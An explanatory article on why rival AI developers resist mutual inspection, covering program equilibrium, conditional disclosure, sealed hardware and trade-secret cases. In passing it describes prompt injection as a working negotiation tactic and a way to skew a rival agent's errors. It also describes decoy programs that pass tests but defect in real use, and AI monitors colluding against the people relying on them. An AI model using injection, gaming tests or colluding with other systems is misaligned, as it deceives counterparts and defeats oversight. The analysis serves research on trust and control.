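# Commercial and national-security barriers to inspection between rival developers' AI systems

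## What inspection between rival AI systems means, and what developers keep secret

In an inspection between rival AI systems, a competitor, the competitor's own AI, or an outsider whom both sides trust examines one party's AI system so that the two sides can rely on each other's conduct. The subject draws on game theory, computer security, trade-secret law and arms control. It arises because AI agents, programs that use an AI model to take actions such as sending messages and placing orders, now deal with one another on behalf of firms, states or people, known as their principals.

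Suppose two rival parcel carriers, Alder and Birch, each have an AI agent negotiate a van swap. Alder runs short of vans in November and Birch in February, so both would gain if each rented the other its idle vans cheaply. Birch's vans go out first, and once November is over, Alder has little reason to send its own. Birch's agent therefore offers fewer vans, at a higher rate, than it would if it could check that Alder's agent will honour the February half of the deal. Alder's agent would likewise pledge more vans for February if it could check that Birch will not pull out in the last week of November.

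Firms already use software to negotiate, though mostly with suppliers. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart has used an automated platform to renegotiate supplier contracts since 2022, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that close such deals at scale.

One experiment suggests how much agents in Birch's position could gain from reliable promises. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had language models play a board game in which a player could promise to pay for a partner's later moves. Players failed to deliver on 32% of those promises on average, sometimes by choice and sometimes because they had run out of chips, with rates ranging from 1% to 94% across models. When players could instead sign a contract that software carried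 out automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The game was simple, and each model played only against a copy of itself. The gain also came from enforcement, so it shows the value of reliable promises, and inspection is only one way to secure them.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call a commitment credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. People can have that belief about each other because a court can enforce a commitment or because breaking it would damage a reputation. An AI agent that its owner can delete and recreate at will has little reputation to lose. Researchers have therefore looked for credibility in the fact that an agent, unlike a person, consists of code and numbers that another party could in principle read.

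### What there is to inspect

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of material that a developer could let an outsider examine. Five groups of material matter most when the outsider is a rival.

| What the owner holds | What an inspector could learn | What a rival could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained model | How the model responds to situations nobody has tried, and whether its internal activity shows signs of deception | Run the model without paying to train it, and alter it at will |
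| Training data and methods | Which harmful or dishonest habits the model had the chance to pick up, and what the developer did about them | Reproduce the selection of data and the safety training in its own model |
| System prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives) and tools | What the principal has ordered, and whether the agent can spend money or sign | Read the principal's limits and tactics, and copy the software around the model |
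| Monitoring and safeguards | Whether anyone would notice and stop an agent that broke its word | Find out what the filters miss and write inputs that get past them |
| Logs of use | How the agent behaved in earlier deals | Obtain customers' data and past prices |

How sensitive each item is depends on who is looking. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades disclosures from minimal to comprehensive. It puts the system prompt in the minimal grade, among the first things a cautious developer might show. The inspector in that paper is a safety evaluator with no stake in any deal, but a counterpart in a negotiation would find the prompt far more useful. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, the buyer's prompt contains its reservation price, the most it will pay, and an order never to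 reveal it. The buyer's payoff is the reservation price minus the price agreed, or zero if there is no deal.

Suppose Alder would pay up to 100 euros a day for a van that costs Birch 60. If they split the gain evenly, the price is 80 and each side gains 20. But if Birch has read Alder's limit in its agent's prompt, Birch can demand 99 and refuse to move. Alder's agent accepts, because it gains 1 by accepting and nothing by walking away. Birch would also look in that prompt for an instruction to honour the February half, so the same file can contain both the evidence that would reassure a counterpart and the secret that would ruin its owner's bargaining position.

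Alder may also be unable to show everything Birch wants to see. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a firm deploying another company's model typically holds the prompts, the logs and the records of the agent's tool calls, while the developer keeps the weights and training data. Inspecting the whole system then requires consent from both companies, which have different things to lose. Some developers publish part of this material. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) names Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as partly open, against a general trend towards secrecy as competition grows. If Alder's agent ran on a model with public weights, Alder would mainly need to guard the agent's instructions, its logs and any further training.

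### Levels of access

Black-box access allows an inspector only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access allows examination of the model's weights and internal activity. Authors disagree about what "grey-box" access, which falls between the two, includes. Charnock and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability that the model assigned to each word, while *AI Forensics* uses it for logs, prompts and tool records without the model itself. A contract that grants grey-box access should therefore specify which meaning applies.

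Black-box access is enough to find out whether Birch's agent, on average, quotes worse terms to one group of customers than to another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and a second network, a probe, to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. Giving the probe access to the classifiers' internals reduced its error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas giving it more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. An inspector can calculate the gap from outputs alone because it is the difference between two averages of outputs.

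In the experiments, black-box access could not reveal whether the owner had tampered with the answers. In a second test, a simulated developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input from the one the inspector had sent. A probe given only final answers scored about 0.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, however many queries it made. Access to the model's internals raised the average score to roughly 0.7. These were toy models with five input features, but the finding is directly relevant to rivals because an owner who expects a competitor to inspect its model has a strong motive to alter what the competitor sees.

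Grey-box access would give Alder word probabilities from Birch's agent. Alder could use them to estimate how likely the agent is to accept an offer that it usually refuses, without repeating the question thousands of times. Alder could not trace which part of the model produces the refusal, because that requires changing the model's internal activity and watching the effect. Charnock and colleagues note that even this modest access lets a recipient infer the model's size and design from the probabilities.

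The case for white-box access rests largely on detecting deception, and the evidence is mixed. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to tell lies from honest replies in four large language models. A model computes its answer in successive layers. Access to the layer closest to the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to that layer and 100 example conversations scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for one with 3,000 conversations and no internal access. To allow lie detection, an owner might therefore disclose the activity of a single layer and keep the weights secret. But the probes were much less accurate on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds, and on one of the new kinds they did no better than chance. White-box access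 can help detect replies that resemble a known kind of lie. Birch, however, wants to know whether Alder's agent will find a reason in February to break its word, and there are no labelled examples of that to train a probe on.

An inspector can learn things from documents and interviews that no test of the model can show, such as who at Alder may rewrite the agent's instructions after the deal, or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. Documents and interviews cannot establish how the model will act in a situation it has never encountered, and they depend on the honesty of the people who supply them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

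Any of these findings can also become outdated when a firm replaces the model behind its agent. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out that such a change may alter the nature of the negotiation with no signal to the other side. In the board game, one model broke 1% of its promises and another broke 94%, so a certificate for the old model may be of little use after a replacement.

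### Who does the inspecting

A developer could send its own engineers to a rival to read its files and question its staff. This is called mutual inspection when each side examines the other, before or during their dealings. Engineers can follow up a strange answer, but they will remember what they saw when they go back to work on a competing product. Direct cooperation between competitors can also raise problems under competition law.

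Using a neutral inspector avoids some of this. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes how auditors in other industries see restricted information, then either vouch for a company's claims or release only anonymous or aggregate results. Brundage and colleagues expect rival governments to need such intermediaries because they are unlikely to grant each other deep access, but also cite mutual inspection of missile facilities as a precedent for direct inspection. Neutral inspectors range from outside auditors, who have limited access, to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Secrets can still leak, since an evaluator who serves several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next.

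The remaining option is for Alder's AI to read Birch's. Hammond and colleagues see one advantage in this, which is that an AI inspector's owner could require it to erase what it has learned, and nobody can do that with a human visitor. They also observed in 2025 that nobody had yet found a practical use for agents reading one another's code.

An AI reading its counterpart differs from a firm auditing another chiefly because the AI may act at once on what it finds. An auditor writes a report, and managers decide weeks later what to do about it. Alder's agent could read Birch's instructions and change its next offer within seconds, without a person reviewing the change. This is appealing because it permits a policy such as "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate", as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) put it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source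 Game Theory*. Two such policies can form a program equilibrium, a stable outcome among programs that read each other. It is also dangerous, because Alder's agent could use a copy of Birch's to rehearse the negotiation ten thousand times in private and then open with whichever message had extracted the most. If it found that Birch's agent was bound to cooperate regardless, it could take the vans in November and send none back.

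Inspection also puts the reader at risk, because a file that Birch submits could contain prompt injection, which is text written to override another agent's instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues staged about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that prompt injection was among the tactics that worked.

### Reasons for secrecy, and tools that might ease it

Owners have three main reasons to refuse inspection. The first is intellectual property. Much of what the table lists is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The second is security, because a thief or hostile state that obtained the weights or the details of the safeguards could use the model for attacks. The third is fear of exploitation, as when Alder worries that Birch will read its reservation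 price and charge that amount.

A system can leak information even if its owner refuses deep access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary black-box queries to recover training data and to distill models, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. An owner who sells access to a model has already accepted some leakage, so the dispute is over how much more an inspector would add.

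Several tools aim to let a rival check a fact without obtaining the material behind it. In escrow, a neutral party holds an asset and may use or release it only on agreed conditions. This suits cases where neither side will go first. Alder and Birch could each lodge a deposit that the holder pays over if the vans fail to arrive. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change its contents. Birch could place its model there and Alder its tests, and only the result would come out. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running inside, can help Alder check whether Birch has swapped the model since the inspection. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Birch might use one to prove that a given offer came from the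 model an auditor had approved, while keeping the model itself private.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines some of these tools without inspecting the agent. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent, whose workings it cannot see. A sealed program holds the family's passport and a 300-euro fee, and both sides verify the program by remote attestation before they sign. The program blocks any action that the agent cannot prove to be within the contract, and it pays the fee once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted. The family does not need to know what the agent intends, but it does need a contract that states in exact terms everything it cares about, and it has to trust the sealed program and the contract's description of what each tool does.

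## What game theory says inspection is worth and what disclosure costs

Game theorists usually study problems like the van swap in a simpler form, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. For Alder and Birch, cooperating means sending the promised vans, and defecting means taking the other carrier's vans and sending none. The real swap happens in two halves, in November and February, but each carrier can decide in advance what it will do, so a single choice is enough to show the temptation to defect. The payoffs here are invented.

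| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alder cooperates | 3 each | Alder 0, Birch 5 |
| Alder defects | Alder 5, Birch 0 | 1 each |

Alder gets more by defecting whatever Birch does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Birch cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch defects. The same holds for Birch, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

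### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by letting each player submit a computer program that makes the choice and can read the other player's program. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to its own text, and otherwise defects. When Alder and Birch both submit this program, each carrier gets 3. If Alder submits anything else, Birch's program defects and Alder gets at most 1. Neither side gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is now stable in a game played only once.

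Tennenholtz also proved that, for any number of players, some program equilibrium yields any outcome they could produce that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. This works because the shared program can specify both the outcome and a punishment for anyone whose file differs. In the table a player can always secure 1, so the result covers the fair deal of 3 each. It also covers a deal in which Birch always sends its vans and Alder sends its own half the time, which gives Birch an average of 1.5 and Alder 4. Reading each other's programs widens the range of deals that can hold, but the carriers still have to settle which one they get.

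The exact-copy rule fails if the programs differ at all. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one agent written in C++ and another in Python, which would defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls such equilibria "extremely fragile", since a second community might write a slightly different version of the program, and the two versions would defect against each other. This is a serious problem for rival developers, whose systems differ because they compete. Two firms that ran identical code would have few secrets left to inspect. Rivals could agree on a small shared module for the decision to cooperate, but each would have to check that the module really controls the rest of the other's system.

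### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used logical proof instead of comparing files. Their programs read the opponent's code and try to prove how it will act, with no limit on the time this takes. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs whose search is limited. Their main example, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches through every proof of up to k characters for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

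DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate too. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true, the opponent then does cooperate. So no program in any language can exploit DupocBot by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, whether or not that program is a copy of DupocBot.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other once k is large enough. This is hard to predict because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both copies would defect.

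The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. It begins by constructing a sentence that means "if the programs can verify this sentence, both will cooperate". If the programs can verify it, they can also verify that both will cooperate, which makes each of them cooperate. The sentence is therefore true, and this reasoning is itself a proof of it. A large k leaves room for the whole argument, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

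The same logic can work against cooperation. Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of CupodBot, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defect against each other when k is large, through a self-fulfilling prediction of defection. This happens even though CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot, since it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues have since given a computer-checked proof that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which leaves CupodBot with the worst payoff in the game.

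Critch and colleagues warn that two organisations that get along mainly because neither understands the other may start to defect once they reveal how they work. They recommend that such organisations first adopt a rule of cooperating when they see evidence of cooperation, and only then disclose their workings. Inspection could therefore end a swap between the carriers that had depended on ignorance and goodwill.

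DupocBot is far from usable in practice. It withholds cooperation even from a cooperative opponent if that opponent's code is too tangled to analyse within the limit. Searching proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with their length, although Critch and colleagues point out that two programs would finish immediately if each tried a known proof first. Running the searches was impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues proved how their programs behave instead. Those programs are a few lines long, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers with no readable rule for keeping promises, and nobody has a method for proving that one will cooperate.

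Running the opponent's program is an alternative to proving things about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates how the opponent would act against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until at some level the 1% chance comes up and the simulated program cooperates. Every level above copies that answer, so both players cooperate. The two sides need not use the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether different robust programs still cooperate with one another, and attributes the compatibility it finds to the fact that facing Oesterheld's program is like facing a copy of oneself. For a commercial rival, though, simulation requires the most dangerous kind of access,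 a runnable copy of the opponent's program.

### How reliable an inspection has to be

Real inspectors see only part of a system and sometimes miss what they are looking for. Suppose each carrier's agent inspects the other before the swap, catches a planned defection with probability q, and never accuses an honest counterpart. If it catches a planned defection, it defects too. Under the table's payoffs, a defector gets 5 if the inspection misses the plan and 1 if it catches it, which averages 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q. An honest carrier gets 3. Cooperation is stable when 3 is at least 5 − 4q, so inspections must catch at least half of planned defections (q ≥ 0.5).

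The threshold depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In general, q must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. If T rose from 5 to 9, inspection would have to catch three out of four planned defections. Above the threshold, better detection adds nothing in this model, because honest carriers get 3 either way. An owner therefore has good reason to offer the shallowest access that meets the threshold.

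We don't know whether any existing method meets that threshold, because nobody has measured q for an agent that might later decide to break its word.

Duclaux and colleagues offer a fuller model of partial transparency. Each program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. A belief is a list of the programs the opponent might be running, with a probability for each. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each possible opponent produces. At one extreme, the map gives probability 1 to the true program, and the game is the same as Tennenholtz's. At the other, it produces the same belief whatever the opponent runs, so programs learn nothing and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

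A version of DupocBot adapted to this setting adds up the probabilities of all the programs it can prove would cooperate with it. It cooperates if the total reaches a set threshold, called its caution. Suppose Alder's agent assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to Birch running programs A, B and C, and can prove that A and B would cooperate. The total is 0.8, so the agent cooperates if its caution is 0.8. If Birch is running C, Alder may lose its vans, so this version lacks the original DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation.

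One theorem in the paper applies to black-box testing. Suppose each player can replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. Then the only stable outcomes in which each player commits to a single program are those of the original game, which here means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of an inspector who sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs. The owner can substitute a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Testing deters cheating only if the program cannot distinguish a test from real use.

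The authors then simulated eight programs with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used here. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 to 1. In one set of runs the beliefs reflected how similarly programs behave, and in another how similar their code is. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

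Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With beliefs based on behaviour and caution at 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Lowering caution to 0.5 reduced the transparency needed for full cooperation to 0.14, or to 0.07 with beliefs based on code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. These figures describe eight toy programs and depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but no single threshold separates it from defection.

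Mutual defection remained a stable equilibrium even when every program could read every other in full. Cooperation prevailed in the simulations because it earned higher payoffs and spread.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a risk. They are motivated by the case of one AI system set to check another, where each would gain by reporting the other even though both do better if both keep quiet. Mutual cooperation in that game is collusion against the people who rely on the check. As an example of agents working together against the purpose of a test, they cite reports that AI agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents ended their own runs to get information for others. They conclude that designers should control how much agents can learn about one another. The same problem arises in commerce. If Alder's and Birch's pricing agents could read each other, the mechanism that secures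 the van swap could also keep parcel prices high for customers. So a regulator might reasonably want to inspect both agents while forbidding them to inspect each other.

### What disclosure costs

Now suppose that inspection reduces each carrier's payoff by L, through leaked know-how, weaker security or a worse bargaining position. Both carriers lose L whether or not they mean to cheat, so the threshold for q stays at 0.5. But L does affect whether they agree to inspection. Each carrier gets 3 − L with inspection and 1 without it, so agreeing is worthwhile only if L is at most 2.

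Deeper access tends to raise both q and L. If reading logs caught 55% of planned defections with a loss of 0.8, each carrier would end up with 2.2 and both would agree. If handing over the weights caught 95% with a loss of 4, each would end up with −1 and both would refuse. Exchanging weights is especially unwise for a single deal, because the gain from the swap ends in February but the rival can keep using its copy.

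Costs may also be unequal. If inspection costs Alder 0.5 and Birch 3, the pair still benefits, because together they gain 4 from cooperating and lose 3.5. But Birch's payoff would fall from 1 to 0, so it would decline. Alder could fix this by paying Birch between 1 and 1.5, but Birch would have to put a credible figure on its loss, which it has an incentive to exaggerate.

Part of L depends on what the inspector does with the information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and Country 2 accepts or fights. If Country 1 thinks Country 2's army is unlikely to be strong, it offers too little, and a strong Country 2 goes to war. Inspectors could prevent this by establishing the army's strength, but they would also learn which of two places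 is Country 2's weak point. Suppose Country 1 would gain 2 by attacking the weak point and lose 3 by attacking the other place. Without an inspection, it has an even chance of choosing correctly and would lose 0.5 on average, so it would not attack. After an inspection, it would attack the weak point and gain 2. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

Rival developers can't be relied on to volunteer reassuring facts about their AI systems, even facts they can prove, because doing so would also disclose facts that are dangerous to reveal. An agent's system prompt, for example, contains both. This is an exception to what economists often expect, which is that parties with good news they can prove will reveal it, and everyone else will treat silence as bad news.

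DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. Each side commits to a program that sets what it will reveal and how it will act, depending on the other side's program. Country 2's program would admit inspectors only if Country 1's program was bound to accept the agreed division and not to attack. Otherwise, Country 2 would reveal nothing and take the action that hurts Country 1 most. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each side at least as well off, on average, as it would be under punishment. This includes every such outcome that is efficient, which in the example means peace.

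Their basic construction requires both sides to use matching devices, so it is as brittle as Tennenholtz's program. They also built a more robust version using Oesterheld's idea of cooperating unconditionally with a small probability. This version lets a cheat gain a little, but when that probability is 1%, their formula limits the gain to about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

Birch can show that its program is committed to behaving well only by revealing the code, which may contain the secret that the program is supposed to guard. DiGiovanni and Clifton, who pointed out this problem in 2023, suggested keeping the rules of conduct in one module and the private information in another. Alternatively, copies of both agents could read each other in full inside a sealed box and report only what each side's program had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box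 would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and powers of commitment that the theory requires. They also doubted that agents trained separately would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated, which would be difficult for rivals.

### Showing a secret without giving it away

Suppose Birch has a routing method that would let Alder deliver the same parcels with fewer vans. Alder will not pay for the method until it knows that it works, but once Alder has read it, Alder no longer needs to pay. Economists trace this disclosure paradox to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Inspection between rivals can be worse than a failed sale, because a developer that opens its training methods to a competitor may give away the same kind of knowledge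 with no buyer in prospect.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), named after the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), models a solution to a disclosure problem. A seller has an invention worth some amount between 0 and 1 to a buyer, but only a fraction of that if the seller has to develop it alone. The buyer can take whatever the seller reveals, so the seller reveals nothing and the sale never happens.

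In the proposal, both sides hand the negotiation to AI agents inside a trusted execution environment. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the environment simultaneously releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either walks away, the environment deletes everything. If the hardware is secure and the agents faithfully serve their owners, then in the only equilibrium the seller reveals the whole invention and the buyer pays for it. The agents split the gain from trade equally. If Birch's method is worth 0.8 to Alder and 0.4 to Birch without a deal, the price is 0.6 and each carrier gains 0.2.

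Stephenson and colleagues then relax both assumptions. To allow for hardware that attackers might break, they divide the secret among environments run by several providers, so that a minimum number of them would have to collude to steal it. The arrangement is safe for secrets up to a certain value, which rises with the number of providers who would have to collude, the chance of catching them and the penalty they would face. If an invention is worth more than that limit, the seller reveals only as much as the limit covers, which is still better than revealing nothing. This is less reassuring for the owner of a leading AI model, because the limit grows in proportion to the penalty, and a set of weights could be worth more than any hosting company could pay.

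Mistakes by the agents do limited damage because the buyer's budget caps any overpayment and the seller's agent turns down offers that are too low. In an example where the seller receives 60% of the value, the buyer still gained on average until errors in the price reached 0.6, on a scale where the best invention is worth 1. Without a budget cap, the buyer stopped gaining at 0.4. But the model treats errors as random, and a rival would try to cause them. For instance, a seller's agent could use prompt injection to push every error in the same direction. Experiments are needed to show how well language models hold up in such a setting.

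The same paper explains why proving selected facts about a secret while hiding the rest may not be enough, because the buyer has to know which facts to ask for. In its example, a buyer who wants a forklift gets proof that the item lifts 10,000 pounds on little gasoline, then receives an elephant. A single proven fact can also help a competitor a great deal. The paper notes that during the Second World War, news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. An AI developer that proved its model could do something new would give competitors a similar hint.

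Unlike someone selling a secret, a developer that admits a rival's inspector wants the rival to leave without it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) addresses this case by modelling an inspector that can commit to forget. It adds an imaginary pill to a standard game. The pill erases chosen memories, and the other players can see who has taken it. Two hostile states could then send generals to examine each other's bases, negotiate a settlement based on what they found, and take the pill before going home, so that neither side could use the visit to plan an attack. People cannot forget on command, but an AI agent in a sealed environment could, if the hardware reliably deleted its memory and no copy survived.

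Schlegel and Sun also show that a party can gain by forgetting. In their example, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days without knowing how much the customer would pay, which could be anything between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers a purchase on the first day raises the price on the second. The customer foresees this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who is known to forget charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average. An inspector in Alder's position might likewise see more of Birch's system if Birch knew that the inspector would retain nothing afterwards.

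Deletion does not erase the result of the talks, a limit that the pill example obscures. If a general comes home having conceded most of the territory, the government can infer that the other army was strong. Likewise, if Alder's agent leaves the sealed environment and suddenly offers Birch better terms, Alder's managers learn something about what it saw.

### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

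All of these models assume that the program a party shows is the program that will act. In Tennenholtz's model, this holds because both players submit their programs to one computer, which compares and runs them. Critch and colleagues assume that each side sees the other's "true operating procedures". In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, a belief may be vague, but it always derives from the program the opponent submitted. Rival firms run their agents on their own machines, so Birch could show Alder an honest agent and send a different one to the negotiation.

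The objection to game-theoretic work on inspection and disclosure is that nobody has shown how a rival could get enough evidence that it has the real code when the owner controls the machine, the files and any other copies. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this problem among the obstacles to putting their scheme into practice, and Schlegel and Sun note that an owner can modify code after an inspection, but neither paper solves the problem.

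The gap threatens the main result because Duclaux and colleagues prove that cooperation collapses when a substitution is undetectable. A decoy that works only some of the time can also be enough to make defection worthwhile. In the worked example, suppose Alder's inspection catches 90% of planned defections when it examines the real agent, but Birch passes off a decoy half the time. Detection falls to 45%, which gives defection an expected payoff of 3.2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

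Even if Birch showed the right code, its managers could still overrule it. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they select. In the van swap, whoever holds the van keys has that authority, so remote attestation, the leading proposal for exposing a decoy, cannot stop a depot manager from keeping the vans in the yard.

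## Commercial secrecy in court cases and company disclosures

In the worked examples above, the number L stood for everything a carrier loses when a rival inspects its system. The actual loss depends partly on intellectual-property law, which determines whether the rival may use a secret it has seen.

### How trade-secret law discourages disclosure

US and EU law both require a trade secret's owner to take reasonable steps to keep it secret, which typically include passwords, confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees can open a file. The owner doesn't have to register or publish anything, and the right lasts as long as the information stays secret.

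Suppose Birch shows its routing method to Alder's engineers without first getting a promise of confidentiality. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. Birch could then do nothing about Alder's use of the method, or about a third carrier that learned it from Alder.

A signed confidentiality agreement avoids this, so the law does allow rivals to inspect each other under contract. But a court decides only afterwards whether the owner's precautions were reasonable, and Birch's lawyers would have to explain why it was reasonable to show the file to the competitor with the most to gain from it. AI agents make reasonable precautions harder to prove. If Birch's agent describes the routing method to Alder's agent during a negotiation, nobody has signed a confidentiality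 agreement, and Birch would have to argue that it took good care of the secret despite giving it to an agent that disclosed it.

Patents and copyright work differently.

| | Trade secret | Patent | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Valuable information that is not generally known | A new and non-obvious invention | Original expression, such as text or source code |
| AI assets it can cover | Weights, training data, training methods, system prompts | Chip designs and some training methods | Source code, documentation and longer prompts; weights are doubtful |
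| What the owner must do | Take reasonable steps to keep it secret | Publish how the invention works | Nothing |
| How long it lasts | Until the secret is out | Usually 20 years from filing | Decades |
| What it leaves rivals free to do | Invent the same thing independently, or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully | Reach the same result by a different method | Write their own code that does the same job |

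Patented methods are the easiest to show a rival because the patent office has already published them. Few developers can rely on patents for training methods, though. US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, the European Patent Office refuses them on mathematical methods as such, and an owner would struggle to detect a competitor using the method privately. Copyright offers weak protection for weights because US law covers only what a human author creates, and an automated process sets the numbers in a trained model. Weights therefore depend on secrecy more than almost anything else a developer owns.

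### What developers have had to prove in court

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. It claimed that OpenAI had recruited its staff to obtain source code and methods for building data centres quickly, and it accused one engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files before leaving. A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), the judge ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate anything. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge gave it no further chance, because it still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. That ended the case in Lin's court, without a trial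 on what Li had copied.

Waymo, the self-driving company that began inside Google, got a better result in an older dispute with Uber. It sued in 2017, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before founding a start-up that Uber bought. Uber settled during the first week of the trial in 2018, giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreeing not to use Waymo's confidential technology. Waymo had a record of the downloads, and Uber's purchase of the start-up linked it to the engineer, while xAI could not connect what it said its engineer had taken to anything OpenAI knew or did.

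An owner that let a rival inspect its system would face a problem like xAI's. Birch could use a log to prove that Alder's engineers opened its file on a certain day, but to prove that Alder's next routing system used what they read, it would need evidence from Alder's own secret code. Alder would also take a risk by inspecting. If it was already developing a similar method, Birch might later accuse it of copying, and Alder would have to prove that its engineers developed theirs independently. A careful company might therefore refuse to look at a competitor's system even when invited.

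Courts can let rivals examine each other's secrets during a lawsuit while keeping those secrets protected. In patent cases in northern California, a standard court order lets the opposing side's approved experts read source code on a secured computer in a locked room, with no internet connection and strict limits on printing. People who have seen certain technical material must then not draft patents in the same field for two years. These restrictions work because a judge can punish anyone who breaks them, whereas two companies that inspect each other by agreement have only a contract to rely on.

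Training data has been inspected in a similar way. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. The experts depended on these machines even though a judge was supervising the process, and in November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the experts' work.

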